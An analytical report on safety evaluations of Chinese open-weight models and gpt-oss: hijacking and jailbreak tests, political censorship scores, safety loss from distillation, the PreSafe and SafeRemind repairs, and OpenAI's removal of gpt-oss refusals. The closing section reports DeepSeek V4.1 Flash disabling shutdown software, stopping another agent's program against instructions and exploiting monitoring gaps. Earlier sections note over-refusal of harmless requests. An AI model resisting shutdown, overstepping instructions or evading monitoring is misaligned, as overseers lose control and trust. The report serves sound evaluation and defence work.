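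None of this shows the measurements are wrong, and several later findings favoured the Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks, and known hijacking attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. A centre that only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have little reason to publish either result. The 2025 safety results deserve to be taken seriously, though independent replication would make them more convincing.

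### Political answers depend on the language

In its 2025 report, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives as the US reference models. According to Daily Security Review, the test had 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports four times as many misleading responses, but the figure in CAISI's summary is for narratives, and one response can contain several.

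As with hijacking, some of the rates are low even though the ratio between them is large. Ticong reports that 5% of V3.1's English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones matched misleading CCP talking points, compared with 2 to 3% for the US models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, so a filter on DeepSeek's service could not have caused this. A company that downloads V3.1 to keep its data out of China therefore gets the same behaviour.

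For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI reported a "CCP alignment score", the average percentage of talking points that the model agrees with when asked a question. For n questions, this can be written as

score = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ / tᵢ)

where tᵢ is the number of talking points linked to question i and aᵢ is the number that the answer agrees with. An answer that repeats one of four talking points scores 25%. An overall score of 25% could therefore mean that every answer repeats a quarter of the official line, or that a quarter of the answers repeat all of it and the rest none. Those two models would be very different to use.

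Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528 scored about the same in Chinese. An English-only test would have missed K2 Thinking's much higher score in Chinese, so a company with Chinese-speaking customers would need to test in Chinese. CAISI calls the results censorship rates, but a refusal to answer contains no talking points. Unless the graders handled refusals separately, a model that avoids the questions would look less censored than one that answers them and repeats the official position once.

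CAISI added questions and narratives between its reports on V3.1 and K2 Thinking, and warns that their scores, 12% and 26%, are not comparable. The higher score is therefore not evidence that Chinese models became more partisan in late 2025. The published results also do not support the Just Security article's claim that CAISI has found the alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. On the expanded question set, K2 Thinking matched but did not exceed the older R1-0528 in Chinese, and CAISI describes it as relatively uncensored in the other three languages. The three reports of 2026 included no tests of political answers.

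More recently, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. Ozerov varied the language and the information the model had about the user, and asked some questions through an agent program. He concludes that the common belief that Chinese models are firmly pro-government is too simple, since some openly criticise the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, for example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and described the violations as extensively documented.

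Ozerov measures something broader than the 2025 report did. A response counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the government positively from a Western liberal viewpoint or favours government authority. A true statement that reflects well on the government could therefore raise a model's score, whereas the narratives in the 2025 report had to be inaccurate or misleading. Readers concerned about false history would need to look at the factual questions separately.

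Mentioning political subjects in a prompt may also affect a model's work on unrelated tasks. The Just Security article cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned subjects the CCP considers sensitive. Testing a model with questions about history would not reveal this kind of problem.

### DeepSeek's scores for V4 Pro and CAISI's

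The benchmark scores that developers publish at release usually shape a model's reputation. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI (2026) put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's results in per cent.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 71 | 46 | 32 (partly estimated) |
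| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. None of these three appear in DeepSeek's report, so CAISI and DeepSeek disagree at least partly because they ran different tests. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so there is no sign that DeepSeek misreported it.

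CAISI kept the PortBench tasks private and used ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that only a few outsiders may have seen, so it is unlikely that V4 Pro was trained on the answers, a problem known as contamination. Contamination of public tests would explain why V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, but 16 behind on PortBench, which also tests software engineering. But V4 Pro may simply be worse at rewriting a whole program in another language, which PortBench requires, than at fixing a reported fault in an existing program, which SWE-bench requires.

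Outsiders can't check whether the tasks in private tests are sensible or the scoring is right. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Showing the private tasks to a second institute under a confidentiality agreement would solve much of the remaining problem.

To turn nine scores into a lag of eight months, CAISI used item response theory, a method from school testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the probability of success is

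pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI used results from 35 models to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converted ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Based on these scores, Opus 4.6 would have a 76% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and GPT-5.5 would have a 93% chance.

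The formula represents a model's ability as a single number, even though V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 in mathematics and well behind it on PortBench. The eight-month lag therefore averages very different gaps, and it depends on how the subject areas are weighted. CAISI weighted its five areas equally, and in one of them, abstract reasoning, V4 Pro's result came from ARC-AGI-2 alone. A company that wants a model for mathematics would learn more from the table than from the average.

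Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.3%, against 87.1% for Opus 4.8.

A developer and an outside evaluator can also get different scores because they set up the test differently. Daily Security Review reports that in 2025 CAISI gave several reasons for such discrepancies, including agent software, token budgets, available tools and randomness. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, so an evaluator who didn't know about the prompt could have concluded that Z.ai had exaggerated its results.

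Even outside scores for the same model can differ. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's evaluation and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. Differences of two or three points between reports are therefore too small to interpret.

### GLM-5.2 resisted known hijacking attacks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with HijackEval, a private benchmark in which an agent works with artificial emails, calendar entries and documents. It collected 31 attacks that were already public and tested them with four malicious tasks and three places to plant the instruction. For each model and each combination of task and place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. This imitates an attacker who practises first, and it keeps lucky results from the practice set out of the measurement.

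None of these attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, even though CAISI had added no filters to protect it. GLM-5.2 is also Chinese and open-weight, so those traits alone cannot explain why DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack in the tests for the 2025 report.

A score of zero against known attacks is still limited evidence, because a developer can train a model to recognise them. In earlier work, CAISI found that an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted old attacks much better than the previous version, but that attacks designed for the new model succeeded far more often. It concluded that evaluators have to adapt hijacking tests to each model.

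For GLM-5.2, CAISI added a program that automatically searches for attacks suited to the model under test, and measured how well the best attack so far worked after each new candidate. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more candidates than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This part of the test covered only one malicious task and one place to plant the instruction, with five runs per model, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. A business should still limit what an agent running GLM-5.2 can do without a person's approval.

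### Refusals that depend on the stated purpose

In the same assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most of the malicious computer-security questions that CAISI asked, but never refused to help develop working attacks.

The questions came from a private set of 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI sent them once in plain form and again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. Other language models graded the responses, counting those that were "fully compliant". They also checked how many relevant keywords each response contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write nothing useful. GLM-5.2 fully complied with few requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed. CAISI does not report how often the graders agreed with people. Each request changes a model's score by 3.3 percentage points, so small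 differences between models mean little.

For the other test, CAISI gave the models ten tasks from ExploitBench and counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. It is therefore very unlikely to refuse such tasks frequently, though it may still refuse some. A model that refused a quarter of them would have about a 6% chance of refusing none in a sample of ten.

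Unlike the ten tasks, the 30 requests state a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 seems to respond to the user's stated intent, which a competent attacker would leave out. CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. SaferAI, a nonprofit, had a similar experience. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-security or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the security test.

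A low refusal rate on these tasks makes misuse easier but also helps some legitimate users. Defenders write test attacks to find out whether a flaw is serious, and refusals can get in their way, as Hugging Face found after the July 2026 break-in. SaferAI had the same problem with Opus 4.7 as an evaluator.

In biology, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than the American ones, and in greater detail. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer could score as high as an equally detailed correct one. The result shows that GLM-5.2 is less cautious than the American models, but not how much its answers would help anyone.

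Filters complicate this comparison. CAISI ran the refusal and hijacking tests on closed models with the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers get, but added none to GLM-5.2 and the other open-weight models. This is a reasonable way to compare what an OpenAI customer gets with what a person gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but a poor way to compare how well the developers trained their models to refuse. DeepSeek's own filter removed about two thirds of R1's unsafe answers, so filters could account for a large part of the gap in biology.

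CAISI could separate the two effects by running the biology and security questions on the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, which it had access to for its capability tests. This would show how many refusals came from the models themselves. GLM-5.2's results are a best-case estimate of its resistance to misuse, because CAISI left its trained refusals in place and people with the weights can remove them.

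### Kimi K3 and the British tests

AISI had already compared open and closed models on computer security. It estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, a smaller gap than the six to ten months it measured for models released between January and September 2025. AISI allowed five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, and CAISI also placed it at that level. Because the two institutes used largely separate tests, their agreement is stronger evidence than a result from CAISI alone, which has a mandate to promote American AI.

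Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code), but not consistently enough to obstruct the evaluation.

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it together and published the results a week after the announcement, before the weights were due to be released. They ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to measure those models' maximum capabilities. The table shows the main results.

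| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench tasks that reached the most serious outcome, out of 41 | 0 | not given | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated network attack, out of 32 steps | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The simulated attack takes place on a company network of about 20 computers, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, but even a low rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. AISI estimated that one such run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

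UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open, so success there does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2's refusals on a separate set of requests, but the institutes did not do this for K3, so their report does not show whether K3 would refuse an openly malicious request. The result also does not show that closed models refuse more, because they were tested with their filters off.

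AISI said it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro once the weights were available. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported on 27 November that Moonshot had released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of these results can be assumed to apply to that model.

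## Distilled and fine-tuned copies and what happens to their safety

By May 2026, people had downloaded DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model almost as often as R1, but CAISI's 2025 safety tests covered only DeepSeek's full-size models. A distilled model takes its starting weights from one model and its training examples from another, so its refusal rate may differ from that of either model. Even training on harmless material can lower the refusal rate, and an attacker who fine-tunes the weights can bring it close to zero.

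### A distilled Llama compared with the original

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared DeepSeek's distilled Llama-70B with Meta's Llama 3.3-70B, from which DeepSeek had built it. They also tested R1, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's closed o3-mini. They used four sets of harmful tasks:

- AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies.
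- The cyberattack test has 377 requests for help with known attack techniques.
- The code test has 500 tasks that involve running malicious or unauthorised code.
- The phishing test has 200 conversations in which the model has instructions to deceive another model, which plays the victim.

GPT-4o judged responses in the first three tests safe if they contained nothing that helped with the harmful request. A phishing conversation counted as safe if the model never attempted the deception. The table shows the percentage of safe results.

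| Model | AIR-Bench | Cyberattacks | Code | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| Distilled Llama-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

The distilled model was less safe than the original Llama on all four tests, but only two of the differences are informative. It scored 27 points lower on the code test and 7 points lower on the much larger AIR-Bench. The difference on cyberattacks amounts to 18 requests and could be due to chance, and the original Llama was already so unsafe on phishing that its score could hardly fall. Within AIR-Bench, the distilled model scored more than 20 points lower on security risks but 11 points higher on hate and toxicity.

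Zhou and colleagues' own jailbreak test contradicts their conclusion that distillation made the model consistently less safe. Jailbreaks succeeded 74.6% of the time against the distilled model and 82.1% against the original Llama. Some R1 traces mentioned the danger before the answer, which may explain the distilled model's lower rate. The distilled model also fully or partly refused slightly more harmless questions that look dangerous, 13 out of 250 compared with 8 for Llama. Distillation therefore changed which requests the model refused, rather than simply making it more willing to help.

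A refusal rate also doesn't measure how useful the unsafe answers are. When both Llama models gave an unsafe answer to the same AIR-Bench question, two reward models generally rated the distilled model's answer as more helpful. The distilled model's phishing messages also scored higher for social skill, at 1.96 out of 5 compared with 1.61, although the grader was Llama 3.3 itself.

### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

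Zhou and colleagues then applied the same safety criteria to the reasoning traces. These are the percentages of safe answers and safe traces:

| Test | Distilled Llama-70B, answers | Distilled Llama-70B, traces | R1, answers | R1, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 46.0 | 40.4 | 51.6 | 48.5 |
| Cyberattacks | 22.3 | 20.2 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| Code | 43.2 | 35.0 | 49.6 | 38.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.7 | 15.3 | 33.2 | 18.9 |

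Traces were less safe than answers in every case, and the gap was widest for jailbreaks. In one example, a user asked how to break into the United Nations' networks. The model considered phishing and access through contractors, then noted that this was illegal and refused. Other traces were less serious because they contained only general information and a plan for a safer reply.

The jailbreak figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. A success rate of 74.6% would leave 25.4% of the distilled model's answers safe, not the reported 28.7%, and the discrepancy for R1 is about seven points. Still, the gap between traces and answers is larger than either discrepancy, and DeepSeek found the same pattern in its own test on HarmBench.

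### Why imitating reasoning could weaken refusals

Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning Llama on examples generated by R1 eroded its earlier safety training. Ordinary chat models usually refuse harmful requests at once, but the responses in reasoning examples start by working on the problem. A model trained to imitate hundreds of thousands of them may do the same with a harmful request, unless it also learns from the examples to stop. DeepSeek did not put the distilled models through R1's safety stage, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that the company documents no other safety training for them.

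This explanation is plausible, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it, and they studied only one distilled model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares several distilled models with the original models, using an attack that adds text to the end of the prompt. Distillation raised the attack's success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 7.9% to 58.6%. However, the distilled versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B resisted the attack better than the originals, and two other Qwen models barely improved.

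The starting models may explain part of this difference. DeepSeek built some distilled Qwen models from base models, which had little refusal training to lose, while the Llama model had already been through safety training. But Qwen3-8B, which the paper also lists as instruction-tuned, became more resistant, so distillation doesn't always weaken safety.

A more direct test is to fine-tune a safety-trained model only on harmless reasoning examples, so that any loss of safety can't come from imitating harmful answers. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) does this with small Qwen2.5 models and 10,000 examples from a distilled collection. A keyword search flagged 146 of the examples, nearly all because the word "ricin" appeared in a science problem. According to the paper, however, its control data also differ from the reasoning data in source and in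 the tags around the trace, so the comparison does not isolate which feature of reasoning examples reduces safety.

Adding refusals to the training examples doesn't always preserve a model's safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that models trained on responses from OpenAI's o1-mini could become easier to jailbreak, although jailbreaks worked on o1-mini only 3.1% of the time. The proposed reason is that the models copied how o1-mini refuses without learning which requests to refuse.

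### Refusals that return when the trace is off

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a distilled model regains much of its lost safety when it answers without a reasoning trace. The tests used StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The distilled Qwen-7B model failed to refuse 70.9% of the requests with reasoning on and 3.1% with it off. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 53.7% to 0.5%.

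These models can evidently still refuse, but reasoning seems to stop them from doing so, which makes "erosion" a misleading word for the change. Turning off the reasoning trace is a poor remedy, though, because it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 50.0% to 19.3%. Even with the trace off, the model complied with about a quarter of the requests in WildJailbreak, which disguises harmful requests in forms such as fiction or role-play.

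### Teaching the model to decide before it reasons

Chen and colleagues' repair method, PreSafe, trains the model to decide whether to refuse before it starts its trace:

1. A safer model, such as the distilled model with its trace off, answers a set of requests. The researchers record which ones it refuses.
2. They train a small classifier on these decisions. For any request, it estimates the probability p′ that the safer model would refuse.
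3. They fine-tune the reasoning model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to answer harmless ones with a full trace. During this training, an extra layer reads the model's internal state just before the trace and produces its own refusal probability, p.

Training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −p′ ln p − (1 − p′) ln(1 − p)

If the classifier gives a request a 90% chance of refusal and the extra layer gives it 20%, the loss is about 1.47. The loss reaches its minimum, about 0.33, when the layer also gives 90%. The training also changes the model's own weights, so its internal state carries more information about danger before any reasoning begins. After training, Chen and colleagues remove the classifier and the extra layer.

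The table compares PreSafe with two earlier methods, SafeChain and R2D, which fine-tune on examples of safe reasoning. All versions start from the distilled Qwen-7B model, and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the refusals. All values are percentages.

| Version | StrongReject, not refused | WildJailbreak, not refused | Harmless requests refused | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
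| Untreated | 66.0 | 64.4 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 89.8 | 42.2 |
| SafeChain | 45.2 | 48.0 | 9.6 | 46.7 | 90.2 | 46.1 |
| R2D | 16.3 | 65.0 | 38.2 | 30.7 | 84.4 | 35.8 |
| PreSafe | 5.4 | 18.8 | 11.4 | 46.0 | 90.7 | 46.3 |

PreSafe improved safety far more than SafeChain did, with little loss of accuracy. The drop on AIME was about one problem out of 30. The extra layer mattered most for disguised requests. Without it, the model failed to refuse 53.6% of WildJailbreak requests. But GPT-5 wrote the training requests, and these also used disguises such as fiction and role-play, so results on unfamiliar disguises might be worse.

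The repaired model is less useful to ordinary users than its accuracy scores indicate, because it refused about one in nine harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Safety scores from different judges aren't comparable. The untreated distilled Llama-8B failed to refuse 52.9% of StrongReject prompts when DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the responses, but only 32.3% when GPT-4o-mini did.

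### Reminding the model while it reasons

SafeRemind leaves the model's weights unchanged. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the method, reports that reasoning traces leading to safe answers often contain a question about whether the request is acceptable, while traces leading to unsafe answers almost never do. SafeRemind therefore inserts such a question into the trace, and the model continues from there.

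To choose the moment, the program measures how certain the model is about its next token, using the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens and p is the probability of each. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, H is 0.69. If one has 90% and the other 10%, H is 0.33. SafeRemind checks this at the end of each line and inserts its question the first time H falls below 0.5. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed itself to a course. The table gives their results for the distilled Qwen-7B model, in per cent, with Meta's LlamaGuard 3 as the safety judge.

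| Measure | Without SafeRemind | With SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, JailbreakBench | 53.0 | 90.0 |
| Safe responses, HarmBench | 45.0 | 90.5 |
| Harmless questions refused | 4.4 | 19.2 |
| MATH-500 accuracy | 88.4 | 86.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond accuracy | 39.9 | 37.4 |

The timing rule reduces the reminder's side effects. When Kim and colleagues always placed the reminder in the trace, all JailbreakBench responses were safe, but the model refused 31.6% of harmless questions and its MATH-500 score fell to 79.6%. They chose the 0.5 threshold partly by looking at JailbreakBench results, which may have inflated that score. But the gain on HarmBench was even larger, so the choice of threshold probably isn't the main reason for the improvement.

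The harmless questions here are designed to resemble dangerous ones, so an ordinary user would be refused less than 19.2% of the time. Two other repair methods led to more refusals on questions from the same collection. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that the distilled Qwen-7B model's refusal rate on these questions rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePath and to 36.4% with STAR-1. Neither version reliably refused when it had to piece together a harmful aim from scattered fragments.

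SafeRemind protects only people who use a service that runs it, because its reminders are not part of the weights. PreSafe's protection stays with the downloaded copy, but an owner who wants unsafe answers can fine-tune that copy again.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure what an attacker could achieve by modifying it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers usually test whether the model they release refuses harmful requests, but a determined attacker can change the model first. They therefore removed gpt-oss-120b's refusals and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model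 from scratch.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. In biology, "High" means the model can give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people much more capability in biology than existing open-weight models.

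The refusals were easy to remove, and the altered model refused almost no unsafe prompts but kept its general abilities. On one biology test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than human experts. The zero score correctly reflected the safety of the downloaded checkpoint but did not show what the weights could do after fine-tuning.

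For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 trained to comply with requests. OpenAI had judged o3 below High. The altered gpt-oss beat this version of o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, the two were about level. The altered gpt-oss also remained weaker than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

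In biology, the altered gpt-oss was generally more capable than the other open-weight models tested, which were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3's thinking version. But on most tests, at least one of those three scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. In computer security, the extra training made little difference, and no version did better than o3. Every model failed the simulated network attacks unless it received hints.

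The study also gives reason to doubt another gpt-oss safeguard, OpenAI's removal of roughly half the data in several biology-related datasets before pre-training. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data was not cut this way, so the cut seems to have removed little useful knowledge.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. In its announcement of 5 August 2025, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, OpenAI says the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The review provided useful outside scrutiny, but METR did not independently repeat the tests.

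### Whether the marginal-risk argument still holds

For gpt-oss, OpenAI gave more weight than in its earlier releases to marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. Considering this makes sense because withholding gpt-oss would have done little good if attackers could get the same help from R1. The comparison may have overstated the risk that gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models. Fine-tuning those models would probably have raised their scores and reduced the difference.

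The argument is weaker as a rule for a series of releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a scale of dangerous capability, and 60 is the highest acceptable score. If each new release is allowed to exceed the previous best by 3 points, the seventh can reach 61, although none of the seven added much on its own. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and say developers must also consider absolute risk.

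The argument that gpt-oss adds little marginal risk is probably stronger now than in 2025, at least in computer security. An attacker can download GLM-5.2, which refused none of the exploit-development tasks in CAISI's test. Kimi K3 once completed a simulated network attack, though the simulation differs from OpenAI's, so the results aren't directly comparable. An attacker who can use such models has little reason to retrain gpt-oss for cyberattacks.

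The finding that gpt-oss stays below High is less certain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that restoring the filtered documents might increase the model's capability. Better tools and training methods could also draw more capability from the same weights, so the 2025 result shows only what the methods they tried could achieve.

The study is even less reassuring about newer models. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025. If open-weight models lagged in biology by about as much as AISI estimates they do in computer security, they would have reached that level by early 2026. Comparing a new model only with other open-weight models of 2026 could make its added risk look small even if all of them had passed the High threshold. To repeat OpenAI's argument for a 2026 release,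 a developer would have to fine-tune the new model for the worst case and compare it with a fixed limit as well as with other open-weight models.

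## DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and other open-weight models acting as agents

A chat test ends once the model has written its answer, but an agent also runs commands, sends messages and changes files, often over dozens of steps. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a "permission denied" error. The agent can correct the one file that causes it, or give every account on the machine full access to everything. In both cases its last message may be "The error is fixed." A test that counts refusals or grades the final text would find nothing wrong with the second fix, because the request and the reply are both harmless.

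An agent can also take a harmful action and then refuse the request, so a grader who read only its final message would record a refusal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, found this often in agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK and Google's ADK, two common frameworks (programs that give a model its tools and standing instructions). They think it happens because these agents make several tool calls at once, before considering what each would do.

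Scores from chat tests are therefore a poor guide to how models behave when they use tools. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 models on nine existing safety tests, and the table gives some of the unsafe rates in per cent. HarmBench sends harmful requests in a chat. PrivacyLens tests whether a model using tools respects privacy. AgentDyn and Skill-Inject plant instructions for the agent to find. Skill-Inject puts them in a skill file, a written procedure that an agent loads for a certain kind of job.

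| Model | HarmBench | PrivacyLens | AgentDyn | Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9 | 41.8 | 85.0 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 87.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.1 | 43.8 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.1 | 49.7 | 8.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.6 | 67.5 | 12.6 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5 | 10.6 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.9 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 59.5 |

Qwen3.5-9B looks safe in a chat but fails two thirds of the privacy tests. Results differ even between tests of the same weakness, so a good result against one set of attacks is little guide to how a model will do against another. Kimi K2.5 almost never followed the instructions planted in AgentDyn but followed most of those in skill files. R1 scored 85.0% on AgentDyn but only 6.5% on InjecAgent, an older test of planted instructions.

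### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash

In late October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, published an assessment of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 working as an agent. DeepSeek had released this update on 17 October. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model was the most used on OpenRouter the following week, processing about 33.6 trillion tokens.

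etnet's *【ＡＩ】機構：DeepSeek新模型安全表現改善，惟仍存失控越權風險* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, five of which it designed itself. They covered whether the model recognises when it is being tested, breaks human rules when working alone, and deceives or manipulates users. The model did better than the earlier V4 models in several areas, including blackmail scenarios, access to potentially dangerous tools and explicit instructions to allow a shutdown.

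Most of the remaining gaps concern oversight. In tests where the model was warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time, but only 2% of the time when Fangcun also told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long-running task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program. Fangcun also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

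Fangcun says it tested the model through DeepSeek's public API between 4 and 25 October, without special access, but the model only came out on 17 October. The dates probably cover the whole comparison, which also included V4 Flash, V4 Pro and the September version of V4.1 Flash. Those three were available on 4 October, so Fangcun could have started with them and added the update later.

IT之家's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 新版本发布* reports that on 17 October DeepSeek switched its interface to the new version but kept the name "deepseek-flash". A script that used that name throughout October would have tested two models without any sign of the change. Anyone comparing the September and October versions has to sort the runs by date. DeepSeek also published the new weights, so other groups can repeat the tests.

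Fangcun took no money or free computing from DeepSeek, and it is a Chinese company criticising a Chinese model, so the suspicion of national bias raised by CAISI's reports doesn't apply in the same way. It has a commercial interest, though, because it works on protective systems as well as evaluation. In *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an interview in the state-run Global Times, Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says the problems are common to large models and not specific to DeepSeek. The company's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, argues that training alone cannot keep agents safe and that they need outside monitoring while they run.

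### What an explicit instruction to allow shutdown changed

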